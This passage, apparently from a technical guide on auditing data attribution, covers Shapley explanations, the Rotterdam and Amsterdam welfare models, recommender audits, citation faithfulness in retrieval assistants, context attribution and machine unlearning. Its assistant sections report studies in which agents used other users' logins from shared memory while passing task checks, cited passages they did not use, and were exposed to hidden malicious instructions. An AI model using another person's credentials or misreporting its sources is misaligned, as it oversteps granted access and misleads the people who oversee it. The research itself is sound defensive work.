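2. Score the training data with two unlike methods, such as EK-FAC and BM25. Use the corrected loss for the gradient method, and match any trajectory method to the developer's optimizer. Compare how the two methods rank whole sources.
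3. Choose some sources to remove and retrain without. Include those that rank highest, those on which the methods disagree, and a few at random, since a check on only the top sources can't reveal influential ones that both methods missed.
4. For each of these sources, also remove the same amount of data at random, and repeat both removals with several seeds. If full retraining costs too much, use a smaller model or continue from a late checkpoint, and state in the report that the test was indirect.
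5. Compare the predicted effects with the measured ones. If they match poorly, report only the measured effects and give no figures for the sources that were not tested.

The report should give a range with each figure. Suppose that leaving out Bank C raises the error rate for self-employed applicants by an average of 2.1 percentage points more than random removal does, over ten seeds, with a standard deviation of 0.9. The auditor could write: "Without Bank C's records, the error rate for self-employed applicants would have been about 2.1 points higher (95% interval 1.5 to 2.7, ten paired runs)." If she had only attribution scores, and one of her two methods ranked Bank C first and the other ranked it last, she should report that she could not estimate its influence.

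## Explaining one decision built from many inputs

Retraining and influence functions can link Ana's score to past borrowers, but she is more likely to ask about her own records. The lender refused her because of a score of 8%, which was based on her bureau file, bank transactions and phone records. To explain how each source affected that score, an auditor has to combine the effects of possibly hundreds of input variables and decide what it means to leave a source out.

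### One share for each source

*groupShapley* (Jullum, Redelmeier and Aas, 2021) applies the Shapley value to groups of input variables. The Shapley value is the average of what a contributor adds over every order in which the contributors could join. Grouping by data source makes sense when engineers have derived many variables from a few sources. The auditor scores Ana with every combination of her sources. When a combination leaves out a source, the auditor fills the gap with other applicants' records and averages the resulting scores. Three sources make eight combinations, and the results might look like this.

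| Ana's records in the calculation | Average score |
|---|---|
| None | 3% |
| Bureau file | 5% |
| Phone records | 4% |
| Bank transactions | 6% |
| Bureau file and phone records | 5% |
| Bureau file and bank transactions | 7% |
| Phone records and bank transactions | 8% |
| All three | 8% |

Ana's score is 5 percentage points above the average applicant's 3%, so there are 5 points to divide among her three data sources. Her phone records add 1 point if they come first, nothing if they come second after her bureau file, 2 points if they come second after her bank transactions, and 1 point if they come last. Over the six possible orders, that averages 1 point. The same calculation gives her bank transactions 3 points and her bureau file 1.

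These shares divide the gap between Ana's score and the average applicant's. As with training data, a source's share can differ from the effect of removing it. Ana's bureau file has a share of 1 point, but her score would have been 8% without it.

Grouping also makes an exact Shapley calculation more practical. The calculation has about 35 trillion times as many terms for 50 separate variables as for five groups.

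### Did the model read it, or was it informative?

The auditor filled the gaps in Ana's file with records from any applicant, whether or not those records fitted the rest of the file. Another standard method uses only applicants who resemble her in the records that remain. A source can get credit under one method and none under the other.

Suppose a simpler model uses only bank income. Half of all applicants have low incomes and score 8%, and the other half score 2%, so the average is 5%. Phone records track income perfectly, but the model never uses them. Ana has a low income, so her score is 3 percentage points above the average, and this is the difference to explain.

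If the auditor changes inputs independently, she combines Ana's phone records with the incomes of random applicants. The average stays at 5%, so the phone records add nothing. If she preserves the correlations between inputs, she averages only over applicants whose phone records are similar to Ana's. They all have low incomes, so the average is 8%, and the phone records seem to explain the whole gap.

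| Ana's records in the calculation | Inputs changed independently | Correlations respected |
|---|---|---|
| None | 5% | 5% |
| Phone records | 5% | 8% |
| Bank income | 8% | 8% |
| Both | 8% | 8% |
| **Share of phone records** | 0 points | 1.5 points |
| **Share of bank income** | 3 points | 1.5 points |

Researchers call these the interventional (or marginal) and the conditional (or observational) Shapley value. Janzing, Minorics and Blöbaum (2019), in *Feature relevance quantification in explainable AI*, use the same example of a model that copies one of two identical inputs to argue that only the interventional value is right. They reason that the inputs cause the model's output, however income and phone use are related in the world, so an input's effect should be measured by changing it and leaving the others alone. They also note that the theory behind SHAP, a popular software package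 for Shapley explanations, was based on conditional averages, but the software approximated them by treating the inputs as independent. An auditor who receives "SHAP values" from a lender should therefore ask which version they are.

In *True to the Model or True to the Data?*, Chen, Janizek and colleagues (2020) defend both the interventional and the conditional version, for different questions. They trained a linear model on loans from the lending site LendingClub, ranked each applicant's variables by each version, and then set the top-ranked variables to their average values one at a time. The predicted risk of default fell much faster with the interventional ranking. This result was close to guaranteed, because in a linear model a variable's interventional value is exactly the change that comes from setting it to its average. But it does show that the conditional version can lead an applicant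 to improve a variable the model ignores.

The conditional version did better when the question was about the world rather than the model. Chen and Janizek's team simulated a drug response that depended on 40 of 1,000 genes, and the conditional ranking recovered more of the 40. In another test, they predicted deaths from health data with a model that never received body mass index. The conditional version still gave body mass index some of the credit, because it correlates with waist size and other variables that the model used. That would be an error if the question were whether the model used body mass index, but it could help an auditor who suspects that a model is using a stand-in for a variable its developers left out on purpose, such as ethnicity.

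Ana agreed to the use of her phone records for fraud checks only, so her complaint is about whether the model used them, and the auditor needs the interventional value. A conditional share of 1.5 points would show that someone could infer her income from her phone records, but it would not be evidence that the lender broke its promise. She may still want to know the conditional share if she is deciding whether to give the records to anyone else.

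*Problems with Shapley-value-based explanations as feature importance measures* (2020) describes a drawback of each version. The conditional version needs a second model of how the inputs relate to each other, and errors in that model become errors in the shares. The interventional version tests the scoring model on combinations of inputs that may never occur, such as a low income with a rich person's phone records. The training data contained no examples of such people, so the model's scores for them may mean very little.

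The conditional version also makes it risky to add up the shares of single variables to get a source's share. Suppose the lender derives nine variables from Ana's phone records and each tracks her income perfectly. Together with bank income, that makes ten interchangeable variables, and each gets a tenth of the 3 points. Adding up the nine phone variables' shares gives phone records 2.7 points, but treating them as one group gives 1.5. A source could therefore gain credit just because engineers had split it into more columns. Jullum and colleagues prove that the two calculations agree when the sources are independent of each other and the model adds up a separate function of each one.

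An auditor doesn't always have to choose a version. Bank income and phone records together get 3 points under either version, so she can report that total with confidence and divide it between the two only when she states which question the division answers.

### Proven limits of these explanations

Income can have a large share even if a small pay rise wouldn't help Ana. If a model reads only income and gives her 8% when the average is 5%, income's share has to be 3 points, because the model has no other input. The share would be 3 points whether her score would fall steeply if she earned a little more or stay at 8% until her income doubled.

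*Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* (Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues, 2022) proves a general version of this. The theorem covers any method whose shares add up to the gap from the average and that gives each input the share it would have on its own when inputs don't interact. SHAP and Integrated Gradients, another popular method, both meet these conditions. For any share given to Ana's income and any model behaviour near that income, the proof constructs a model that has both by adjusting the scores of applicants very different from her. Someone who sees only the shares therefore can't count on doing better than a coin toss at predicting how the model would respond to a small change in her income.

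The theorem is about the worst case, and it doesn't hold for very simple models, such as linear ones. But the problem also appeared in ordinary neural networks that Bilodeau's team trained on standard datasets. SHAP and Integrated Gradients were about as accurate as random guessing for determining whether raising an input would raise the output, and whether the model was sensitive to that input at all.

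A share of zero is also weak evidence that the model ignored an input. If a model read only Ana's income, and that income happened to give her exactly the average score, its share would be zero. A non-zero interventional share does show that the model read the input, provided the share is larger than the error in the calculation. To show that the model ignored her phone records, the auditor would do better to change them many times, resubmit the application each time and see whether the score ever changes. Bilodeau and colleagues recommend such repeated queries, which don't require a method for dividing credit among inputs.

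Retraining causes a separate difficulty for rankings of input variables by importance. Caraker, Arnold and Rhoads (2026) prove in *The Attribution Impossibility* that when inputs are strongly correlated and equally useful, no ranking can be faithful to each model, stable when the developer retrains, and complete, meaning that it ranks every pair. This is because training can produce one model that relies more on, say, income and another, equally accurate, that relies more on the ratio of debt to income. A faithful ranking has to put income first for one model and second for the other, so it isn't stable.

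Input rankings were unstable in 68% of 77 public datasets. This instability can affect the letters that American lenders must send to refused applicants, giving the main reasons for the refusal. In a simulated credit model with inputs correlated at 0.9, 28% of those reasons changed from one retrained model to another. But at correlations of 0.5 to 0.7, none changed, because one input mattered clearly more than the other.

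As a remedy, Caraker and colleagues propose training 25 or more models, averaging their explanations and reporting a tie where the models disagree. This is useful to a regulator who wants to know what a lender's training procedure tends to produce, but less useful to Ana, because the lender used only one model to refuse her. If that model relied on her income, an explanation that names income is correct for her case, even if a retrained model would have relied on something else.

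*Local Additive Feature Attribution* (Sarpong and Commey, 2026) surveys such methods, concludes that none is free of assumptions, and argues that anyone who publishes shares should publish the assumptions too. In Ana's case, that means stating at least whom the auditor compared her with and how the calculation filled in the missing records.

### Rotterdam's 315 inputs

From 2017 to 2021, the city of Rotterdam used a model to rank its roughly 30,000 welfare recipients by their risk of breaking the benefit rules. The city built it with the consultancy Accenture. The model took 315 inputs, including age, gender, neighbourhood, language skills and caseworkers' personal assessments, and passed them through 500 decision trees, each with up to nine questions. The city investigated about 1,000 of the highest-scoring people in an average year.

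The investigative newsroom Lighthouse Reports and the magazine WIRED examined the model in detail. Lighthouse Reports' *Unprecedented experiment on welfare surveillance algorithm reveals discrimination* (2023) describes more than 100 freedom-of-information requests in a dozen countries. Of the dozens of cities the journalists contacted, only Rotterdam shared its code. It handed over the trained model when it faced possible court action, but refused to release the training data, citing privacy. Instead it sent a web page of charts, and the page's source code turned out to contain the real records, without names. The journalists thus got complete access partly by luck, in a case that Feathers (2023) covers in *It Takes a Small Miracle to Learn Basic Facts About Government Algorithms*.

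Each item allowed a different test. The code included a script for checking whether the model flagged some groups too often. The city admitted it had never used the script. With the model, the journalists could score anyone they could describe, and the training data gave them realistic examples. The data also underrepresented young people, even though age was the most important input and young people scored high. Only 52 people in the data were under 27, while a representative sample would have had about 880.

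For each input, Lighthouse Reports compared the scores of real groups, such as men and women. It then made two copies of the data, one with everyone listed as a man and one with everyone listed as a woman, and compared each person's two scores. These comparisons differ in much the same way as conditional and interventional Shapley values, because real men and women also differ in other inputs. Women's scores were 0.01 higher on average, on a scale from 0 to 1. When only gender changed, the difference was almost 0.02, so other inputs had offset part of the effect. Parents were over-represented among high scorers by a factor of almost 1.7, but making everyone a parent of one child gave a factor of only 1.09, so most of the gap came from other things that parents have in common.

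About 20 inputs measured some aspect of language, so changing one input at a time would have missed its effect. When the journalists changed the inputs for Dutch proficiency together, people with poor Dutch were about 2.2 times as likely to be flagged as people with good Dutch. The journalists also found more than 130 rules linking inputs, such as that a parent must have at least one child, and changed linked inputs together to avoid scoring people who could not exist. Some unlikely profiles remained, such as people over 60 with small children.

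An empty field could also affect a score. Caseworkers were less likely to comment on matters such as attitude when a person had poor Dutch, and in one of the journalists' test profiles the missing comments raised the score slightly. An auditor who groups inputs by source should therefore count a source's blank fields as part of its contribution.

The journalists couldn't determine whether the model's mistakes affected some groups more than others, because they never received the outcomes of past investigations. Their tests also describe patterns across thousands of people, while someone under investigation wants to know about her own case. According to one of the investigation's articles, carried on the Rainforest Journalism Fund's site, Rotterdam paused the model in 2021 after outside auditors found, among other problems, that residents couldn't tell whether it had flagged them, which they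 would need to know before an explanation of their score could help them.

### Amsterdam's readable model

Amsterdam tried to avoid these problems with a much simpler model called Smart Check, which picked out welfare applications for investigation. It drew on municipal records such as addresses, family composition, income, assets and earlier claims, according to the Max Planck Society's *Automatically disadvantaged?*. The model had only 15 input variables, none of which was an applicant's gender or ethnic background.

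The city chose an Explainable Boosting Machine, which learns a separate curve for each variable, sometimes with extra terms for pairs of variables, and adds up the results. Anyone with the curves can read off how much an applicant's income or address added to her score. They don't need to estimate this with Shapley values, and they know which inputs the model used.

However, the curves couldn't show which groups the model would wrongly select more often. When the city tried the model on recent applications, without consequences for the applicants, the model wrongly selected people with non-Western nationalities almost twice as often as people with Western ones. This could happen even if none of the 15 variables mentioned nationality, because some of them could correlate with it. The training labels came from past investigations, and the city admitted that its labelling was open to subjective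 interpretation, so the model could have learned bias from the labels despite being readable.

The city then reweighted the training data, and the gap between Western and non-Western applicants almost disappeared. But in a live pilot from June to August 2023, new gaps opened in the opposite direction. The model wrongly flagged Dutch applicants more often than non-Dutch ones, and women 22% more often than men. It also led to more investigations, while the share that found a problem hardly improved. The city shelved the model that November. Lighthouse Reports, which also analysed this model, thinks the cut-off score was probably too low, which would explain the extra investigations. It found the reversed bias harder to explain, even though it could inspect every curve in the model.

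Access was easier than in Rotterdam, but privacy law kept the city from releasing applicants' records. Instead, the journalists designed tests, and the city ran them and shared only totals. The journalists saw no sign of tampering, but they had to take the numbers on trust, and the city could not exactly reproduce some of its own earlier results.

### A film that one route never proposed

A recommender system's decision may depend on several programs as well as several kinds of data. Large services often use parallel retrieval routes, each proposing items in its own way, such as by popularity or by what similar users liked. The system merges the lists, and a final model ranks the remaining items. An auditor might want to know which route kept an item off a user's screen.

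*FunnelAudit*, a study of recommender systems by Li and colleagues, gives the example of a user who was not shown *Mary Poppins*. Nine routes each proposed up to 200 films. The system gave each film a merged score, kept the 200 with the best scores, and displayed the ten that the final model ranked highest. Seven routes had proposed *Mary Poppins*, but the final model ranked it 15th.

SimpleX-I2I, one of the other two routes, had not proposed the film, and switching it off alone still leaves the film outside the top ten. But switching it off does make a difference when three other routes are already off. With only those three off, the film falls below the cut-off for the 200 candidates and stays off the screen. Switching off SimpleX-I2I as well brings the film back into the 200, and the final model ranks it sixth.

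This happens because the system merges lists by adding up points. For each list a film appears on, it gets the route's weight divided by the sum of 60 and the film's rank on that list. With a weight of 1, fifth place is worth 1/65, or about 0.015 points. A route that leaves out *Mary Poppins* gives points only to other films. Since the merged list has room for only 200 films, those points can push *Mary Poppins* out, and switching the route off removes them.

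SimpleX-I2I scores 1/4 on the graded measure of responsibility, which falls as more other changes are needed to make something decisive. The low score is appropriate because the finding depends on a configuration that the system never used. In the actual run, *Mary Poppins* was among the 200 but ranked too low in the final ranking to be shown. An auditor can say that the route helped to keep the film out in this technical sense, but not that fixing the route would have led the system to show it.

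Li and Luo's team repeated the analysis for 258,809 user-item pairs, drawn from data on films, beauty products and online retail, using three ways of merging the lists. Switching off one route at a time (or, in one design, the rule that allots places to routes) identified only 0.36–7.45% of the cases in which a component was responsible for an outcome. Shapley values correlated well with responsibility overall, but for items kept off the screen, the component with the highest Shapley value was responsible only 25–61% of the time.

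For 90–98% of the items kept off the screen, no combination of switches would have brought the item back. The cause in those cases may be the final ranking model, which the audit left fixed, or a lack of data about the item. Changing the merging rule added an item to the screen or removed one in at most 2.4% of cases, but it changed much of the list of responsible routes for items that stayed off the screen under both rules.

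All of these results come from a pipeline that the researchers rebuilt from a published design and ran on public data, not from a production service. Its nine routes can each be on or off, which gives 512 configurations, few enough to test them all. Thirty routes would give over a billion. Testing only 128 random sets of other changes for each component still found 71–94% of the responsible cases, but nine routes allow only 256 such sets, so the sample covered half of them. With thirty routes, a sample of that size would cover almost none.

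## Auditing assistants that draw on many users' documents

An AI assistant built on a language model merges text, rather than lists of items as a recommender system does. Suppose an employee of the invented lender asks the company's assistant when the contract with Bank C ends. The assistant's software searches the company's files and copies the best matches into one long input, called the context. It adds notes saved from earlier conversations (the assistant's memory), the results of any tools it has run (such as a database query), and the messages of everyone in the conversation. The model then writes an answer using this context and the information stored in its weights during training.

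The context grows as the assistant works. *Ghost in the Agent* (2026) defines the context at each step as all earlier inputs, outputs and reasoning joined into one sequence. A passage the assistant read at step 1 can therefore affect step 20, either directly or through something it wrote in between.

Run-time data of this kind is much easier to record than training data, because the company can save the text. An auditor can also delete a passage and run the model again in seconds, without retraining it. But it is hard to tell from the saved text which passages affected the answer. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* (2026) notes that a language model processes its context as a single stream of tokens that may come from several sources. Any of those tokens can affect every later word, so a log can prove that a colleague's email was in the context but not that it changed the answer.

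### Citations and what the model used

Many assistants cite the documents they retrieve. *Correctness is not Faithfulness in RAG Attributions* (Wallat, Heuss and colleagues, 2024) calls a citation correct if the document supports the statement, and faithful if the document also helped produce the statement. A model asked for the capital of Germany could write "Berlin" from its weights and then cite a retrieved page that agrees. The paper calls this post-rationalisation and reports it in up to 57% of citations.

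Khan and Bhuyan (2026) repeated the test with better controls in *Attributable Post-Rationalization in RAG Citations*. They had a model answer a question from five passages, copied four words of its answer into a passage it had not cited, and asked again. In one case, the model had named Heath Ledger as the actor who played the Joker and cited an article about him. After the change, it gave the same answer but cited the plot summary of a Batman cartoon, which now ended with the four copied words. The citation moved to the altered passage for 9% to 15% of claims on three sets of questions based on Wikipedia, and for 3% on a set based on other web pages.

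Three other models, which developers had trained further with rewards for correct answers, did no better. The experiment was large enough to detect a change of about seven percentage points, so it could have missed a smaller benefit. The results show that a few matching words can determine which article a model cites, though the model may still have used the article it cited at first.

Without controls, one version of the test would have been misleading. Khan and Bhuyan copied the words into passages that the answer already cited for a different sentence, and the model cited those passages again 79% to 90% of the time. It cited them every time without the copied words, so copying did not explain the high rate. Wallat and colleagues reported their rates without such a control, so the 57% is not directly comparable.

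Abbas, Zia and Windridge (2026), in *Cited but Unused*, tested whether the facts in a model's answers came from the passages it was given or from its weights. They took a date or number that appeared in both the passages and the answer, replaced it in the passages with a false one, and asked again. The model had used the passages if its new answer contained the false value, and its weights if the original value remained. Across six models, 1.2% to 15.7% of the claims came from the weights, and the four largest models attached citations to at least 89% of those claims.

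These rates depend on how far the false value is from the true one. For one model, the rate was 4.6% when the false date was two to five years off and 16.3% when it was more than a century off. Small editing mistakes also affect the rates. When the researchers changed the text of the passages but not their titles, the rates roughly doubled, because a model could still read the true date in a title such as "2016 Summer Olympics".

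Companies often check citations by having another model judge whether the cited passage supports the claim. Abbas and colleagues found that this check was no better than chance at identifying claims that came from the model's weights, with AUCs between 0.45 and 0.55. The task is even harder in ordinary use, because the passages and the weights usually support the same claims.

Comparing the probability of the disputed word with and without the context worked better, with an average AUC of 0.79. This requires token probabilities, which the developers of leading closed models don't release, and it measures what the model could have written without the context. One model could produce 220 of the tested values without any passages, but when given an altered passage, it followed the passage for 191 of them. An auditor therefore can't conclude that an assistant ignored a document just because its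 weights already held the fact.

### Removing passages and running the model again

Context attribution looks for the passages that caused a statement, whether or not the model cited them. Cohen-Wang, Shah and colleagues (2024), in *ContextCite*, do this in three steps:

1. Split the context into parts, such as sentences. Delete a random half or so of them, and measure how probable the model's original statement is with what remains. Repeat this with other random selections.
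2. Fit a simple model that predicts the probability (converted to log-odds) by adding up one score for each part that was present. The fitting method, LASSO, pushes the scores of unimportant parts to zero.
3. Read each part's score as its contribution to the statement.

This takes fewer runs than there are parts because most statements depend on only a few parts. In one example, 32 runs were enough for a context of 98 sentences. *Learning to Attribute with Attention* (2025) applies the same procedure to individual tokens. The procedure is especially good at finding text that has a large effect not duplicated elsewhere in the context. When Cohen-Wang and colleagues hid malicious instructions in a context, ContextCite ranked them as the most influential part more than 95% of the time.

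Repeated information is harder to audit. Suppose Priya's email and Tom's meeting minutes both give 31 January as the end date of Bank C's contract, and nothing else in the context mentions the date.

| Passages in the context | Probability that the model answers "31 January" |
|---|---|
| Both | 98% |
| Priya's email only | 98% |
| Tom's minutes only | 98% |
| Neither | 2% |

Removing either passage alone changes nothing, so a leave-one-out test gives both a score of zero, as it did for redundant training data. Random removal does better. With Priya's email present, the probability is always 98%. Without it, the probability is 98% or 2%, depending on whether Tom's minutes are present, which averages 50%. The email and the minutes therefore each score 48 points. Log-odds would give the same even split. If the email had been the only passage with the date, it would have scored 96. An auditor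 who sees the 48 might expect the probability to fall by that much without the email, but removing the email alone would not lower it at all.

Yuan, Yao and colleagues (2026), in *One Fact, Many Places*, measured how often facts are repeated in long documents with charts and tables. About a fifth of the questions in their main sample depended on a fact that also appeared outside the passage marked as its source. In financial reports, about half did. They then tested four models on contexts containing such copies. For between 41% and 56% of the correct answers, the model still answered correctly when the researchers hid the marked passage, but not when they hid every copy. When copies were present, ContextCite gave the marked passage about a third of the score it gave to passages whose fact appeared only once.

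An auditor can deal with this by finding every copy of a fact and removing them all together. This shows whether the answer depended on the fact, but Yuan and colleagues point out that no combination of removals can show which copy the model used. If the employee had permission to see Tom's minutes but not Priya's email, the auditor could report that the assistant put the email into the context without permission, but not that the answer came from it.

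A model's weights can act as one more copy of a document's content. Abbas and colleagues tested on one model whether ContextCite could tell if a claim came from the passages or from the weights. Its AUC was 0.51, barely above the 0.50 expected by chance. ContextCite was not designed for this task, but an auditor might easily use it that way.

### One user's information in another user's answer

When several people share an assistant, something it saved for one of them can affect its answers to another. *No Attacker Needed* (Yang, Li and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of an assistant that answers questions about hospital records. One user asks how many patients there were last year and explains that she means the past 12 months. The assistant saves the exchange. Another user later asks the same question, meaning the calendar year, and gets an answer for the past 12 months with no sign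 that anything is wrong.

Yang and colleagues measured the effect by running the later user's task with and without the earlier exchange in the shared memory or conversation. With the exchange present, the assistant failed 57% to 71% of the tasks it completed correctly without it. The researchers chose exchanges and tasks that were likely to conflict, so these figures don't show how often such failures happen in an ordinary office. An auditor can use the same comparison to investigate a real complaint if the company has kept the memory as it was at the time.

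They also tried having a language model remove personal conventions from each exchange before the assistant saved it. This reduced the rate from 57% to 6% in a simulated Slack workspace. On two hospital databases, the rate fell only from 71% to 33% and from 60% to 41%, because the assistant also saved and reused program code that still contained the conventions.

An assistant can have another user's data in its context without acting on it. In *Whose Credential Is It?*, Liu and colleagues (2026) pooled the logins of all 99 users of AppWorld, an existing simulated set of apps, in one shared memory. For 85% of the apps that a task required, the search returned another user's login, but one assistant used such a login in only 0 to 3 of 60 runs, depending on how the notes were worded. The researchers then replaced the user's own login for one app with someone else's, worded as if it were the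 user's. Each of the seven models tested used it in at least 28 of 35 runs. In 29 runs by three of the models, the assistant passed the official check for completing the task while using another person's account, so a log of successful tasks would not have revealed the problem.

Stating the owner's name in each saved note reduced misuse from 92 of 305 paired runs to 1. Writing the wrong owner's name brought back much of the misuse, so the name has to come from the system's record of who was logged in. Only a separate memory for each user completely stopped the search from returning other people's logins. *A Survey on Long-Term Memory Security in LLM Agents* (2026) describes another study, MemLeak, that also traced disclosure between users to searches of a pooled memory.

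Filtering by permission can make an assistant less useful. *GateMem* (2026) tests assistants that many people share in simulated hospitals, offices, schools and households. In the hospital simulation, an assistant using GPT-5.4 and an ordinary memory search failed to protect restricted information in 25% of tests. A search that accounted for who was asking and the access rules cut this to 11%, but the share of legitimate requests that the assistant answered properly fell from 65% to 37%.

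### Labels that follow data through an assistant's steps

A company can also label its documents, much as Meta labels its data, and keep the labels attached through each of an assistant's steps. In *APPA* (2026), each label states who may read the data and how far to trust it. When the assistant combines two pieces of data, only people allowed to read both may read the result, which takes the lower of the two trust levels. If Priya, Tom and Lee may read an email, and Tom, Lee and Sara may read the minutes of a meeting, then only Tom and Lee may read an answer based on both. *SPA* (2026) treats even a summary of an untrusted email as untrusted.

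The difficulty is deciding which documents an answer is based on. *Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control* (2025) gives the safe rule that a response inherits the labels of everything in the context. This rule can't miss a source, but it leads to the label creep that Meta encountered in its data warehouse. *Optimizing Agent Planning for Security and Autonomy* (2026) describes a design that reduces label creep by having a separate model read untrusted data, so that the model planning the work never sees it.

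Another approach is to work out which messages influenced a response, then generate the response again from those messages alone, so that the new response needs only their labels. This also helps an auditor, because a document left out of the final context can have affected the answer only by affecting which messages the system kept. *Ghost in the Agent* instead gives each label a confidence score. The score is an estimate, because it depends on judging what caused the model's output.

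### What a log must hold

To replay an answer, an auditor needs more than the question and the reply.

| Record | What the auditor can't do without it |
|---|---|
| Model version, settings and standing instructions | Test the system that gave the answer |
| The exact context, in order, with the owner of each part | Remove a passage and run the model again |
| The search query, the documents found, their scores and the version of the search index | Explain why a document was included, or what would have replaced it |
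| Everyone's permissions at the time | Tell whether the assistant broke a rule that has since changed |
| The random seed | Separate a passage's effect from chance |
| Memories saved and actions taken afterwards | Follow the effect to later users |

The search scores are necessary because, if Priya's email had not been in the company's files, the search would have put the next-best document in its place. Deleting the email only from the context leaves that document out. Ojewale and colleagues recommend keeping dated versions of search indexes, instructions and tool definitions, as developers do with models.

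An auditor may not be able to reproduce an answer exactly, even with a complete log. Khan and Bhuyan made their models always choose the most probable next token, so that identical contexts would give identical answers. Yuan and colleagues could not control the randomness of GPT-6.1 Sol, and on 3% of one set of questions it gave both right and wrong answers to the same input. An auditor should therefore replay the unchanged context several times before removing anything from it. She can't replay it at all if the developer has withdrawn the version of the model that produced the answer.

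Companies may not have kept the records an auditor needs. Foalem, Da Silva and colleagues (2025), in *Logging Requirement for Continuous Auditing of Responsible Machine Learning-based Applications*, examined 85 public software projects that used or discussed tools for fairness, privacy or explanation. The developers commonly logged performance, but not the results needed to check fairness, privacy or explanation.

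Keeping everything also has drawbacks. A log of exact contexts duplicates the company's emails, personnel files and even passwords, and people who aren't allowed to open the originals may be able to read it. The amount of text in the log depends on the assistant's design. In *GateMem*'s tests with a small model, an assistant that read the whole shared history used about 4,000 to 7,600 tokens per question, while one that searched for relevant parts used fewer than 2,000. Document owners also need a way to have their data removed from the log. *Who Remembers What?* (2026) proposes a shared memory that records where each entry came from, which would let users inspect and delete the entries that came from them, but the paper doesn't test this.

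A company can reduce the risk by logging a reference to each document and a hash of the passage instead of the passage itself. The auditor can then rebuild the context from the original files, under their current access rules, and use the hashes to check that the passages have not changed. But a hash does little to protect a short, easily guessed value such as a salary, because anyone with the log can hash every likely figure and compare. And if Priya deletes her email, the auditor can still show that it was in the context but can no longer test whether it changed the answer.

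## Removing a source, and building models that allow it

If Priya deletes her email, the office assistant can no longer retrieve it for new answers. Bank C can't withdraw its borrowers' records as easily, because they helped set the weights of the lender's model. It wants the lender to use a model that behaves as if it had been trained without those records.

*Machine Unlearning* (Bourtoule, Chandrasekaran and colleagues, 2019) defines removal in a way that allows for the randomness of training. A removal method works if training on a source and then removing it produces every possible model with the same probability as training without that source. The definition applies to the method rather than the resulting model because a model's weights can't prove which data produced them, as the work on forged training records showed.

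Companies may say "removed" when they have done much less than this, such as deleting only the stored records. *Machine Unlearning for Large Language Models* (Xu, Du and colleagues, 2026) points out that blocking an answer can also leave a source's influence in the weights, and that copies can survive outside the model, in search indexes, caches and an assistant's memory. The lender would also have to recalculate its table of default rates by postcode.

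### Retraining everything, or only a part

The simplest method is to train a new model on the other three banks' 150,000 records. An auditor can check this by repeating the training, or the lender can prove it cryptographically. In *zkUnlearner*, a data owner privately tells the developer which of her rows to drop. The developer retrains without them and publishes a commitment to the new model, so that a proof can show it was trained on the reduced dataset. Retraining removes only the rows that the developer leaves out. If Bank A also supplied some of the removed repayment histories, the new model will still learn from Bank A's copies.

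Bourtoule and colleagues reduce the amount of retraining with a method called SISA (sharded, isolated, sliced and aggregated training). The developer divides the data into shards, trains a separate model on each, and combines the models' predictions by a vote or an average. Removing a record means retraining only the model whose shard contained it. If the lender divides its 200,000 borrowers into ten equal shards, removing one borrower means retraining one model on the other 19,999 borrowers in that shard.

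| Borrowers to remove | Shards affected | Records to train on again |
|---|---|---|
| 2,000 from one branch of Bank C, all in one shard | 1 | 18,000, about a tenth of the data |
| The same 2,000, spread over every shard | 10 | All 198,000 that remain |
| All 50,000 from Bank C, filling two shards and half of a third | 3 | 10,000 |

In the last case, the lender can just delete the models for the two full shards. Sharding therefore saves the most retraining when the developer groups the data by source, and it saves none when the source being removed is in every shard.

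The savings also shrink as requests accumulate. Ten requests from random borrowers would affect 6.5 of the ten shards on average, and thirty would affect 9.6. Slicing saves more time by adding each shard's data in stages and storing the weights before each stage. With five slices, removing a record from the first slice requires retraining the whole shard, while removing one from the last slice takes a third of that work.

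The drawback of SISA is that each model learns from less data. With 20 shards of 50 slices each, Bourtoule and colleagues handled eight deletion requests on a dataset of shopping records 4.63 times as fast as with full retraining, and lost less than two percentage points of accuracy. On ImageNet, a much harder dataset of images in 1,000 categories, they handled 39 requests only 1.36 times as fast, and accuracy fell by 19 percentage points. Starting from a model trained on other images recovered most of that loss. Grouping by source could make the problem worse for the lender. If most self-employed borrowers came from Bank C, the other banks' models would have been trained on few such applicants but could still outvote Bank C's model.

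An auditor can check one shard by retraining it, which takes a fraction of the compute needed to retrain them all. She also needs evidence that the shards stayed separate, since tuning one model on another shard's data would break the guarantee.

### Approximate unlearning

Retraining even one shard of a large language model can cost too much, so many researchers try to adjust the finished weights instead. One method, gradient ascent, reverses ordinary training by raising the loss on the unwanted data. Some approximate methods come with a guarantee, stated in terms of two small numbers, ε and δ. For any test that someone might run on the model,

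probability of a positive result after removal ≤ e^ε × (probability after training without the source) + δ

The same must hold with the two models swapped. Suppose δ is zero and a test is positive for 5% of models that never saw the source. If ε is 0.1, the test can be positive for at most 5.5% of models after removal, so it can hardly tell the two apart. If ε is 5, the multiplier is 148, so the guarantee is almost meaningless.

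Sarmasarkar, Koloskova and Koyejo (2026) tested how well such methods work in *Auditing of Unlearning Algorithms*. They trained a model with a random half of some candidate batches, applied the removal method to that half, and tried to guess from the resulting model which batches had been used. After perfect removal they could only have guessed at random, so their success rate gave a lower bound on ε. Methods passed if their guarantees applied to the networks tested. A method whose proof assumes a simpler kind of loss had an ε of at least 142.5 on an image classifier.

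A good result in this audit is weaker evidence than a bad one. Gradient ascent, which has no guarantee, scored only 0.17 on Shakespeare's plays but 79.5 on images. One of the guaranteed methods scored about zero even with settings that guaranteed only an ε of 100,000, so the audit can miss a lot. The audit also takes at least 60 rounds of training and removal, and it tests the method in general rather than the one model Bank C wants to know about.

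Removal methods have mostly done badly in recent tests on language models. Qian, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Leak-Resistant Unlearning*, tried six methods on three models and found that indirect questions could often still retrieve the supposedly removed knowledge, and that some of it could return later. *Knowledge Beyond Language* (2026) reports that facts removed in some languages persisted in others. Zhou, Zhu and Liu (2026), in *Rethinking the Verification of Machine Unlearning*, showed that checks based only on outputs can pass a model whose internal representations have not changed, and that comparing those representations before and after removal is more reliable.

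These results show that the methods often fail to remove knowledge, but an auditor shouldn't treat every remaining fact as a trace of the source. A model retrained without a publisher's articles might know the same facts from other newspapers. The auditor should compare the model with one retrained this way, but retraining is practical only for small models.

Evidence that satisfies an owner can also be misleading. In *Widen the Gap, Hide the Gap*, Tiwary, Srivastava and Prathosh (2026) judged eleven removal methods on four criteria: whether the model forgot the data, whether it kept its other abilities, whether outsiders could tell what had been removed, and whether the developer had evidence to show the owner. No method did well on all four. Their own addition greatly improved the scores, but it uses the original model to draft answers and then rejects those that seem to depend on the removed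 data, so the company would still be running weights trained on that data.

### Keeping sources apart from the start

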